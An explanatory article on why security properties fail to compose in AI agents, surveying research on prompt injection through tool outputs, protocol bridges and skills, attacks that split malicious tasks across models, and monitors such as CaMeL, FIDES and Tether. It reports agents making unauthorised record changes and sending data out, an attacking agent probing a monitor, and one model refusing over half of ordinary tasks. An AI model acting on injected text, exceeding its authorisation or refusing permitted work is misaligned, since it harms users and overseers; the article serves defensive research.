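Each of the permissions behind the Copilot Cowork leak looked reasonable until someone considered them together. Proving every component secure might not have prevented the leak, depending on what the proofs established. A property composes if a whole system has it whenever all its parts have it, and several well-regarded definitions of security do not compose.

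### Two secure machines in a loop

Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference applies to deterministic systems, where the inputs determine the outputs. Daryl McCullough extended it to systems that can respond to the same input in more than one way. His version, generalised noninterference, requires that any sequence of secret inputs could have preceded what an observer without clearance sees. McCullough (1988) found in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* that connecting two systems that each satisfy such a definition can produce a system that violates it.

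The counterexample has two machines that process secret messages and eventually return a secret reply to each one. An outsider may send the first machine a public request to cancel, which it passes to the second. If either machine has no secret message in progress when it receives the request, it may send a public notice that there is nothing to cancel, but it never has to.

Each machine is secure on its own. The outsider learns nothing from silence, because the announcement is optional. An announcement shows only that the machine is idle now. The machine may already have received and answered any number of secret messages.

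Now suppose each machine sends its secret replies to the other as new messages. A secret message that enters this loop keeps circulating. If transfers take no time, one of the machines is always working on it, so they can't both be idle when a request arrives. An outsider who gets the announcement from both machines therefore knows that no secret message has entered the loop.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, shows how a hostile program with access to secrets could use the loop to send signals. It either submits a message or submits none, and the outsider sends a cancel request to find out which. If an idle machine makes the announcement half the time, the outsider's chances of seeing each outcome are:

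| Who announces "nothing to cancel" | No secret message | Secret message in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Neither machine | 25% | 50% |
| Only the first | 25% | 25% |
| Only the second | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 25% | 0% |

McLean calculates that each signal carries about a sixth of a bit. McLean also considers whether the machines could leak before they were connected, since a program could flood a slow machine with messages and make its announcements rarer. If each machine works much faster than the program can send, it is always idle when a request arrives, and its announcements reveal nothing. The loop still leaks under this condition, so the leak comes from the connection.

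Secure components can form an insecure system because of feedback. McLean proved that generalised noninterference survives when two systems run side by side and when one passes its output to the other. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback. Generalised noninterference protects secrets by requiring that certain runs remain possible, so that an observer cannot rule them out. In a loop, each system's output must match the other's input, which eliminates some of these required runs.

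An agent also contains a loop, because the model calls a tool and then reads the result. McCullough's example means that proving generalised noninterference separately for the model and for the tools would not prove it for the whole agent, although the example does not show that agents must leak.

Stronger definitions avoid the problem. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes restrictiveness, which still holds after systems that satisfy it are connected. McLean proposes separability, which requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public one, as if the two ran on separate computers. Each of McCullough's machines fails this requirement even before they are connected, because it cannot announce that it is idle while it has a secret message in progress. Separability also rules out some harmless systems, such as one that records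 public activity in a secret audit log. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, define a property that allows the log, and prove that connecting systems with this property preserves it. All three properties concern only which behaviors are possible, so a system can satisfy them and still leak secrets through differences in how likely those behaviors are.

### A theorem with three capabilities

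*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a simpler result about what agents can do. It represents an agent by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or making a booking. Each rule lists some capabilities and what an agent with all of them can also do. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), contains every capability the rules make reachable from A. To calculate it, we start with A, add the result of every rule whose requirements are all in the set, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

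The counterexample has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f. Only f is forbidden, and the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give f:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each of the first two sets is safe, but their union is not. In Alice's case, u₁ could stand for reading her account number, u₂ for fetching any web address, and f for sending the number to a stranger.

The calculation can take several rounds. In Spera's longer example, an agent that books a trip to Paris starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and reading the user's profile.

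| Round | New capabilities | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search flights, search hotels, check visas | Understanding the request |
| 2 | Find the best price | The profile and both searches |
| 3 | Book a flight | The best price and the visa check |
| | Book a hotel | The best price |
| 4 | Issue an itinerary | Both bookings |
| | Quote insurance | The flight booking |
| | Recommend activities | The hotel booking |
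| 5 | Offer a discounted package | Both bookings and the insurance |

Suppose a policy forbids booking flights. An agent that can only understand requests stops after the first round, and an agent that can only read the profile gains nothing. Each agent is safe alone, but together they can book a flight in round 3. This can happen only when a rule has more than one requirement, because if every rule had just one, anything reachable from the combined set would already be reachable from one of its parts.

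Spera concedes that the phenomenon was already known. The same structure appears in logic programming and in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes. Security researchers have also spent decades studying attacks that combine permissions. Spera claims only the precise formulation for agents as new.

The paper also concludes that an architecture that checks its components separately has no formal guarantee of safety, however carefully people design the components. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which covers only a check of whether a component can reach something forbidden by itself. A stricter check that never approved u₂ would make every combination of approved components safe, but it would also prevent any legitimate use of u₂.

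Another option is to check the combined set. The closure of {u₁, u₂} contains f, and Spera's algorithm calculates it in time proportional to the size of the rule list. Spera describes recognising a smallest unsafe combination as computationally hard, but the same algorithm can do it quickly by testing the combination, then testing it again with each capability removed in turn. Listing all such combinations can be hard because there may be a huge number. In practice, the bigger difficulty is writing the rules. If nobody has noticed that two tools together can send out an account number, the pair will pass the check.

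To estimate how common joint requirements are, Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks that use several tools. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed several capabilities at once. The rate was 47.4% in the first collection and 36.5% in the second. For the first collection, an automatic rule identified the joint requirements, and two people checked a tenth of the sample. Results from two further collections are pending. These rates show how often the structure that makes the theorem relevant occurs, not how often safety fails, and they include harmless cases such as needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight. A provisional patent covers the methods, so Spera has a commercial interest.

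### Agent protocols joined by a bridge

Companies increasingly connect agents through shared protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. A program called a bridge can join the two protocols, so that the output of an MCP tool influences what an agent delegates through A2A.

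*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) proposes composition safety, the principle that the security properties of individual protocols must still hold when shared infrastructure connects them. In the paper's main example, an attacker takes over the bridge between MCP and A2A by putting an instruction into an MCP tool's output. The bridge then gives an A2A agent more authority than anyone granted it. In another example, one protocol asks for the user's consent before a sensitive operation and the other does not, so a bridge can avoid asking by routing the operation through the second protocol.

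Zheng and Zhang wrote formal models of five such combinations and stated 21 properties that should always hold. For example, no agent should gain capabilities beyond its original grant because of a flaw in the other protocol, and every action of the bridge should appear in at least one protocol's audit log. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model can reach, which found violations of 20 of the 21 properties. In the model where one tool server passes requests to another, all five properties failed.

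According to Zheng and Zhang, analysing each protocol alone could not have detected any of the 20 violations. This is partly true by definition, because the properties refer to the bridge, which a model of one protocol does not include. The individual protocols were also insecure, since the same project checked five of them separately against 11 principles and found 33 violations. McCullough's machines each satisfied the security definition before they were connected, whereas many of the 20 violations begin with a known weakness in one protocol that spreads through the bridge.

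The models contain only two or three agents. The violations are still valid counterexamples, but the models may differ from real software. Zheng and Zhang describe the findings as preliminary and are withholding the full attack traces until they have notified the developers. They found that none of the protocols specifies what a bridge must do, so bridge developers have no security requirements to meet.

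### Skills that conflict

*CoSA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of skills in running agents. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when it needs them. A recruiting agent might have one skill for scoring CVs and another for updating candidates' records. Every skill in the study had passed a scan for hidden attacks, undeclared behaviour and openly unsafe content.

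The first experiment tested combinations of public skills chosen because their inputs and outputs fitted together in a way that might cause a conflict. It used 60 requests that named the skills to use. Each request ran twice, once with the whole combination available and once with only one of its skills. The model, files, policy, built-in tools and permissions stayed the same. A run counted as a violation only if it had a concrete effect, such as protected information reaching an unauthorised recipient, an unauthorised change to a record, or an unauthorised program starting.

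| Skills available | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| The selected combination | 41 of 60 | 55 of 60 |

In one case, the first skill assessed a candidate's fit for a role, the second recommended a final interview, and the third could change the candidate's stage in the recruiting system. The agent treated the recommendation as permission and moved the candidate to the final interview, although the system had no valid authorisation on record. In another case, one skill collected material about a candidate because it was relevant to the task, and a second skill submitted it to an outside workspace. The request included a warning that relevance did not mean the recipient was authorised to see the material.

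Zheng and colleagues found that restrictions often got lost when one skill passed its output to another. A summary of confidential notes may lack their confidentiality label, and the next skill may treat an advisory score as a decision. The task still succeeds because the next skill can use the output as input.

The experiment shows that these failures occur, but not how often they happen in ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues chose combinations that they suspected would conflict, and the requests told the agent which skills to use. They say the test was meant to find mechanisms, not to estimate frequency. The control tested only one skill from each combination, so the difference may partly reflect whether the agent had the skill that performs the risky action. Testing every skill separately would have been more informative. In Mira Chen's case, the user had also asked the agent to update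 the recruiting system, so the update counts as a violation only because the policy required a separate authorisation.

In the main experiment, agents chose their own skills for 288 business tasks, using five language models and three agent programs. An attacker added two or three skills to each pool of 49 to 73. The added skills were designed to conflict with the existing ones, and each addition passed the scan. The share of runs with a violation rose from 35.02% to 58.45%. GPT-5.6 had the smallest increase in each agent program, between 8 and 15 percentage points.

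In one of the agent programs, adding the attacker's skills raised the rate from 31.94% to 54.24%, while adding the same number of randomly chosen ordinary skills lowered it to 26.39%, so the larger pool did not cause the increase. However, the researchers tried only one random selection. The result therefore applies to deliberate attacks and is little evidence of what happens when someone installs an ordinary extra skill.

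A language model judged the violations, and GPT-5 helped to explain them. The analysis found a chain of events involving an added skill in all 1,162 runs that became violations after the additions. This is suspicious because agents vary from run to run, so some of these changes probably happened by chance. Another 150 runs stopped being violations after the additions. The overall increase in violations does not depend on these explanations.

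A scanner that looks for conflicts across a whole pool did not detect the added danger. It gave each pool the same single high-severity alert before and after the attack. Spera's check of a combined set works because the rules are known in advance, but here the relevant rule, that a model would treat a recommendation as permission, was not known in advance.

Zheng and colleagues also built a guard that checks, before each consequential action, whether the information may go to that recipient and whether someone has authorised that exact action. On recruiting tasks in one agent program, it reduced violations from 65.28% to 6.67%, while the completion rate for permitted work fell only from 66.67% to 65.00%. But direct blocking explains only part of the improvement, because the guard correctly blocked a harmful action in just 115 of the 360 runs, and in 221 the agent produced no harmful action.

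### When the attacker does the combining

An attacker can also combine components that their developers never connected. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with access to a strong model that refuses malicious requests and a weak model that accepts them but lacks the skill to carry them out. The attacker splits a malicious task into difficult but harmless parts for the strong model and easy but malicious parts for the weak one.

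The study tested two ways of splitting a task between the weak model and the strong one. In one, a person divides the task. In the other, the weak model writes harmless questions related to the task, the strong model answers them, and the weak model uses the answers to complete the task. With these methods, combinations of models produced vulnerable code, hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets much more often than either model alone.

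This resembles the Mosaic Prompts of Glukhov and colleagues, but here no single provider sees all the requests. It also has the structure of Spera's example, with skill as u₁, willingness as u₂ and the malicious result as f. Checking the combined set would again reveal the danger, but nobody can run that check, because the provider of the strong model sees only harmless questions and the weak model may run on the attacker's own computer. Testing a new model together with existing ones would give its developer a better estimate of the risk, but it would not stop an attacker who has both.

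### Definitions that survive composition

Cryptographers have a general solution to the composition problem, at least for components they can define exactly. Ran Canetti introduced this solution, called universal composability, in 2001. It starts from an ideal service, an imaginary trusted party that does the job perfectly. For private messaging, the ideal service delivers each message unchanged and reveals only its length to the attacker.

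The definition compares the real protocol with this service from the point of view of an environment, Z. The environment stands for everything else that might be running. It chooses the users' inputs, sees their outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient attacker on the protocol, there is an efficient simulator that attacks the ideal service and makes this difference negligible for every efficient Z:

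|Pr[Z outputs 1 with the protocol] − Pr[Z outputs 1 with the ideal service]|

The simulator has to imitate everything the real attacker could show Z, using only what the ideal service reveals. If it succeeds, the real attacker gains nothing beyond what the ideal service allows. For an encrypted message, the simulator can encrypt a string of zeros of the right length. If Z could distinguish that ciphertext from the real one, someone could use Z to break the encryption.

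Goldwasser and Micali's encryption fails this test for sending messages over a public line. When an attacker flips an encrypted bit, the receiver outputs an altered message, so Z can distinguish the real system from the ideal service, which never alters messages. Adding a message authentication code fixes this.

Canetti proved that any larger system that is secure with the ideal service stays secure when the real protocol replaces that service. If someone could detect the replacement from outside, we could treat that observer and the rest of the system as a single environment that distinguishes the protocol from the ideal service. The definition requires that no efficient environment can do this. If the system uses the protocol 1,000 times, we replace one use at a time, and the differences still add up to a negligible total.

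This lets cryptographers build large systems in stages. Encryption and message authentication together turn a public line and two secret keys into a private channel. A pseudorandom generator can then produce both keys from one shorter key, and the channel needs no new security proof.

Such a strong definition excludes some useful designs. A commitment scheme lets one person fix a choice now and reveal it later, like a sealed envelope. Canetti and Marc Fischlin proved that two people cannot achieve universally composable commitment by exchanging messages alone. The two people also need something they both trust, such as a random string published in advance.

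Assume–guarantee reasoning is a more modest method from software engineering. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds as long as the assumption does. Engineers verify the whole system by checking that the other components' guarantees satisfy each assumption. For example, Alice's mail display might guarantee that it sends nothing out, assuming that summaries contain no image addresses. A filter could satisfy this assumption by deleting all such addresses from the summaries.

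The method can also handle Spera's example. The developers would record the assumption that nothing connected to the component with u₁ has u₂, and the check would fail before anyone joined the two components. This works only if the developers know the combination is dangerous.

When components in a loop rely on each other, the proof avoids circular reasoning by going one step at a time. If every component has behaved properly so far, then every assumption has held so far, so each component must behave properly at the next step. The argument suits rules of the form "this never happens", which someone could check by watching a single run.

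A composition principle by Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport works with assumptions of this kind, but it does not directly cover noninterference. McLean explains that the principle applies only to properties of individual runs. If noninterference were such a property, removing some of a secure system's possible runs could never make the system insecure. But a program that may display any digit becomes insecure if the only runs left are those that display its secret digit.

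### What a language model would have to guarantee

These methods require an exact description of each component's inputs, outputs and permitted behaviour. The description must include every channel an attacker could use, so a description of the mail display that left out image loading would be useless. The guarantee must also hold for every input the component might receive, or at least every input that fits a stated assumption. In cryptography, the total chance of failure must stay small even after thousands of uses.

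A language model makes each of these hard to provide. Universal composability requires comparing the model with an ideal service, but nobody has an exact definition of a perfect summary or email reply. One could define the ideal service by its limits, such as any summariser that never reads the account number, but keeping the number out of the model's input enforces that limit without proving anything about the model.

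The input is also hard to restrict. Zheng and Zhang point out that in agent protocols a language model interprets the messages, so its response to an injected instruction is probabilistic. A random system can still have a security proof, as Goldwasser and Micali's encryption does, but nobody has a comparable proof for a general-purpose language model and every text a stranger might send. A low failure rate on a benchmark is no substitute for a proof, because another component in the loop may keep producing inputs that the benchmark never included.

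Natural language also makes it hard to state what one component may assume about another's output. A simple check can confirm that a value from a database is a date, but a model may treat a paragraph from another model as evidence, advice or an instruction, depending on what else is in its prompt. The CoSA agents that treated recommendations as permission had received correctly formatted data. Passing only answers from fixed lists, as *Trident* does, reduces this problem, but the receiving component loses the detail that made the language model useful.

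Components also change, and a proof about one version of a model does not cover the next. The CoSA experiment shows that a few additions can greatly change how often an agent breaks the rules. Anyone who relies on assumptions and guarantees has to check them again after each update.

Some composition proofs already apply to agents, but they differ in how much they require of the model. Villa and colleagues' two-model theorem requires both models to be secure already, whereas Dongol's agent–monitor theorem relies on the monitor and allows the model to obey hostile text, within limits.

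## Enforcing security outside the model

Like Dongol's theorem, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies on a monitor instead of the model for security. The position paper, published in May 2026, proposes enforcing the policy at the "action boundary", the interfaces through which an agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or changes stored data. If the monitor blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect, the system is still secure even though the model attempted the action.

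The paper argues against relying on the model alone because instructions in natural language are often ambiguous about what an agent may do, and small changes to a model's input can change its behaviour. People can read a written rule, check it against a specification, and tighten it without permitting anything it used to forbid.

A monitor is also useful when nobody is attacking. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 office-style tasks. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent made a change that nobody had authorised. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change, and a test that checks only the goal would count those runs as successes.

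### Permissions, checks and labels

Least privilege limits an agent to the actions its task requires. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a developer who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. A phone app's developer can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, but an agent's permissions depend on the request, so someone or something has to work them out each time.

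Complete mediation requires every action to pass a check. The reference monitor can consist of several parts, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, as long as no path avoids all of them. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, the shared package service was an unchecked path. The position paper concludes that the enforcement was incomplete and rejects the view that capable models cannot be contained. One incident cannot settle whether such models can be contained, but it shows that a single overlooked service can defeat a whole set of sandboxes.

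Information-flow control tracks data after the agent has read it. Each piece of data carries labels for its secrecy and trustworthiness, and anything computed from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. If either document comes from an untrusted source, the summary is untrusted too.

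### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise her latest message and email the summary to Bob.

1. A planning model reads Alice's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a program:

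```
message = read_latest_email()
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", message)
send_email("bob@example.com", summary)
```

2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores the message in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the message and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers. The summary inherits the labels of the message.
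5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against the policy. For example, a policy may forbid sending private data to anyone who is not allowed to read it.

If the message contains an instruction to fetch the attacker's web address, the assistant cannot carry it out, because no line of the program fetches anything. The attacker can still distort the summary Bob receives.

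CaMeL offers two guarantees. The first, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent makes only the tool calls its plan allows, and that only the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan runs but cannot add a branch. The second is that no tool call violates the policy.

The policy guarantee holds only if the interpreter tracks data correctly, which the current one does not always do. Suppose a program sets a reply to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a stranger's email contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the reply can keep its trusted label even though its value depends on the email. CaMeL also assumes that the user, the tools and the planning model are trustworthy, which is a weaker position than treating every model as untrusted. Keeping hostile text away from the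 planner protects it from injections, but if the planner writes a bad plan by mistake, only the policy check can stop the harm.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes performance with CaMeL as comparable to that of an undefended agent. In a test reported in *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival defence that lets the model choose each tool call as it goes, completed 59 but did not stop every attack. SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison themselves with an adapted version of CaMeL, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

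Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller drop in task completion with newer models when they ran CaMeL in every agent of teams doing industrial maintenance tasks. The drop averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models and was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had switched off all the data policies, so the fixed plans alone caused the drop. Most failures occurred because an agent learned only after reading a result that it needed to take a different step.

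Their main finding is that CaMeL's first guarantee does not compose. In one test, a user asked a team of three agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans. But the agent in charge put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planner read the injected instruction and added a line that emailed the data to the outsider.

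Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem affects any team of agents that has a tool returning untrusted data and lets agents include tool results in their requests to each other. Their repair gives each request two parts, a trusted instruction and a set of variables that the receiving planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the first guarantee now also depends on correct tracking. In 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the repair. On the maintenance tasks, the repair lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

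### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner decide one step at a time. FIDES shows the planner a tool's result directly if the result is at least as trusted as what the planner has already read, and hides anything less trusted in a variable.

Suppose Alice asks the assistant to check three emails and add any meeting they propose to her calendar. The planner can ask a quarantined model whether an email proposes a meeting and read its answer, which is limited to "yes" or "no". A policy can allow this because one word has little room for an injected instruction. A second query extracts the date and time into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The planner may also open an email in full, but doing so makes the planner's context untrusted, and the policy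 then blocks important actions.

FIDES guarantees that every tool call either satisfies the policy or does not run. One basic policy allows important actions only if the decision and the inputs are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of steps. Then

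d₁ ≈ d₂ ⟹ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

where ≈ means that the public parts are the same. As long as the agent takes the same steps, the secrets cannot change anything public. The property does not cover secrets that affect which steps the agent takes. An agent that posts "done" only when a secret digit is even satisfies it, although anyone who sees the post learns something about the digit. Noninterference would forbid this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use public tools afterwards. Their proof also assumes correct labels and a deterministic model, and it ignores leaks through timing.

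Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without a policy obeyed 152 injections, and FIDES with its policy checks turned off obeyed 21. With the checks on, neither agent obeyed any. These figures leave out attacks that only altered text and actions that the policy permitted. The percentages of ordinary tasks completed were:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
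|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data recovered some of the lost tasks in three of the four areas. In travel, the policy blocked little, and GPT-4o's trouble with variables made FIDES perform worse than the ordinary agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

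Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES because commercial agents often ask for approval before important actions, while the benchmark lets the undefended agent take them without asking. They built a successor, PRUDENTIA, which tells the planner about the labels and policies so it can avoid violations. PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES without any human approval, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals when they were available.

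PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which makes the data trusted. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But a mistaken endorsement can do more damage than a mistaken approval, because if the user misses an instruction hidden in the email, the planner will read it as trusted text.

### Tether

CaMeL and FIDES depend on tools with clear functions, such as sending an email. A coding agent often runs commands instead, and a command that launches a script could do almost anything. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor from Google that observes what each command actually does before letting its effects through.

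Tether runs the command on a temporary layer over the file system and records its system calls (requests to the operating system). A proxy holds back any network traffic. Tether translates the recorded activity into 11 basic actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both.

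In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and tries to upload it again. The two upload commands are identical, so a fixed list of approved commands would either allow both or block both. Tether allows the first upload, marks the report as sensitive after the copy, and blocks the second upload. It still blocks the second upload if the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files before adding it to the report.

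Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule to a policy can never override an existing refusal. They also proved seven security properties of the 24-rule policy used in their tests, including that secret data never leaves the local machine and that the agent cannot gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs cover every starting state and action sequences of any length.

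However, the proofs begin with the 11 basic actions and do not cover the tracing. If the tracing missed a copy, the new file would keep its harmless label and the monitor would allow the upload. Sistla and colleagues tested the tracing with randomly generated commands and an agent that tried to get past the monitor. The tests exposed gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. Over three versions of Tether, the attacking agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero. That result is encouraging, but it comes from only ten tasks and is not a proof.

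The researchers also replayed recorded runs of coding agents and compared Tether with Auto Mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because it judged commands by their text. But the comparison includes only runs that Tether can fully trace, which excludes those with background processes or databases. Tether can block such activity completely, but that would also disrupt legitimate work. The researchers also refined their policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so it may cause more false alarms elsewhere. Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. If one run in 10,000 were an attack, Tether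 would block about 470 harmless runs for each real attack.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Tether's trusted computing base includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the network proxy and Lean itself. Most of this is ordinary software, which people can in principle verify.

Language models may make such proofs easier to produce. Sistla and colleagues had a model write the proofs about their policy, as Dongol did for the theorems about agents, and a proof checker then verified every step.

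A verified trusted computing base may therefore become more realistic, but a proof about one component can be very narrow. For example, a proof that a mail program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size does not cover longer inputs or other properties. The program could still load an image whose address contains Alice's account number, because it would be working as designed. To verify Tether's tracing, someone would first have to specify how every relevant system call can move data. Such proofs also do not establish how the model behaves or whether the policy is right.

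### Wrong policies and spreading labels

An enforcement system can work correctly and still allow harm if its policy is wrong. Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026) tested enforcement and policy selection separately in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, using a method that enforces rules while a model writes its tool calls. No attacks succeeded when the policies were correct. When language models chose the policies from the user's request, security depended on how accurately they chose.

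Proofs about a policy can expose some mistakes, but only if someone has stated the property the policy should have. According to Sistla and colleagues, the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. But an agent's policy may have to change with every request.

Labels cause a different problem, because they can spread until the policy allows almost nothing. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input affected its output, so the output has to inherit the labels of everything the model read. One untrusted email in the context can make every later decision untrusted. In FIDES's tests, adding labels and a policy to the ordinary agent reduced its success on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

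Tether has a similar problem. If an agent searches every file on a computer for a word, Tether treats the agent as having read any secrets in those files and blocks what it does next. Such reads caused 17 of the 74 false alarms.

Hiding data in variables slows the spread, and so do endorsements. The position paper also suggests measuring how much each input affects the output, for example by removing it and seeing what changes, which could make labels more precise. But an attacker might find an input whose influence the measurement misses, so a guarantee based on these labels would be weaker.

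### Clicks and harmful text

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, where an action may carry too little information for a security policy to be applied to it. A click at certain coordinates might open a menu, delete a file or approve a payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to such agents. The planner cannot see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it can foresee. CaMeL's plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

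This version of CaMeL retained up to 57% of the undefended agents' performance on large commercial models when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. In the same comparison, only 28% of first attempts succeeded. FIDES achieved similar results on a smaller set of tasks, but it sends the whole history to the planner at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

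Fixed plans also allowed an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Neither of the two extra checks the researchers tried reliably stopped this kind of attack.

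For web browsers, Christodorescu and colleagues point to the requests sent to websites as a better place to enforce security. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request, which shows what the click will do much more clearly than the click itself. The defence ceLLMate therefore enforces its policies on these requests, using information from the websites' developers. Desktop programs have no common format equivalent to web requests.

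Other attacks succeed without any forbidden action. An injection can make an assistant leave the important point out of a summary, and a jailbreak can get a model to explain something dangerous to the user. A coding agent can add a flaw to a file it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other require a judgment about content, which a monitor that checks only actions and data flows cannot make.

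### Why the model still matters

The model's own behaviour is an important defence against harm of this kind, as are filters that read its output. Better models also resist more injections. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. But Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

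These attacks were not adapted to the models, so even GPT-5.5's perfect score is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a contest in which all 13 leading models obeyed some injections, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% across 272,000 attacks. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails could expect about five successes.

Better models and better enforcement help each other. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, stronger models generally lost less performance under CaMeL, and Foerster and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the planner's quality. A model that rarely attempts forbidden actions also causes fewer interruptions for the user.

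Some enforcement can happen while the model is writing. Cardei and colleagues use diffusion language models, which begin with a rough version of the whole text and revise it repeatedly. If the user has asked to share a report with Alice, their method limits the recipient field to "Alice" at every revision, so it does not need to recognise a prompt injection that names someone else. The policy still has to come from outside the model, and the method does not change text that the policy does not cover.

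## The dispute over whether a general definition is possible

*Foundations of Language Model Security*, the outline of a workshop at the 2026 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, states that the field lacks shared formal definitions of security comparable to differential privacy. The organisers ask how researchers should formalise the security of language models, and whether any framework could do for it what differential privacy does for privacy. They also ask how to design evaluations that others can reproduce and that are hard to game, and whether secure systems lose usefulness because current designs are poor or because the loss is unavoidable. The organisers do not appear to have published any answers yet.

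*Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, reports on a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in November 2025. One working group described security informally, as the question of whether someone can hijack a system into doing something dangerous or destructive. Another proposed certifying AI systems with badges, but the certifier would first have to specify the system's tasks and the harms to test for. The seminar produced recommendations and open questions, but no formal definition.

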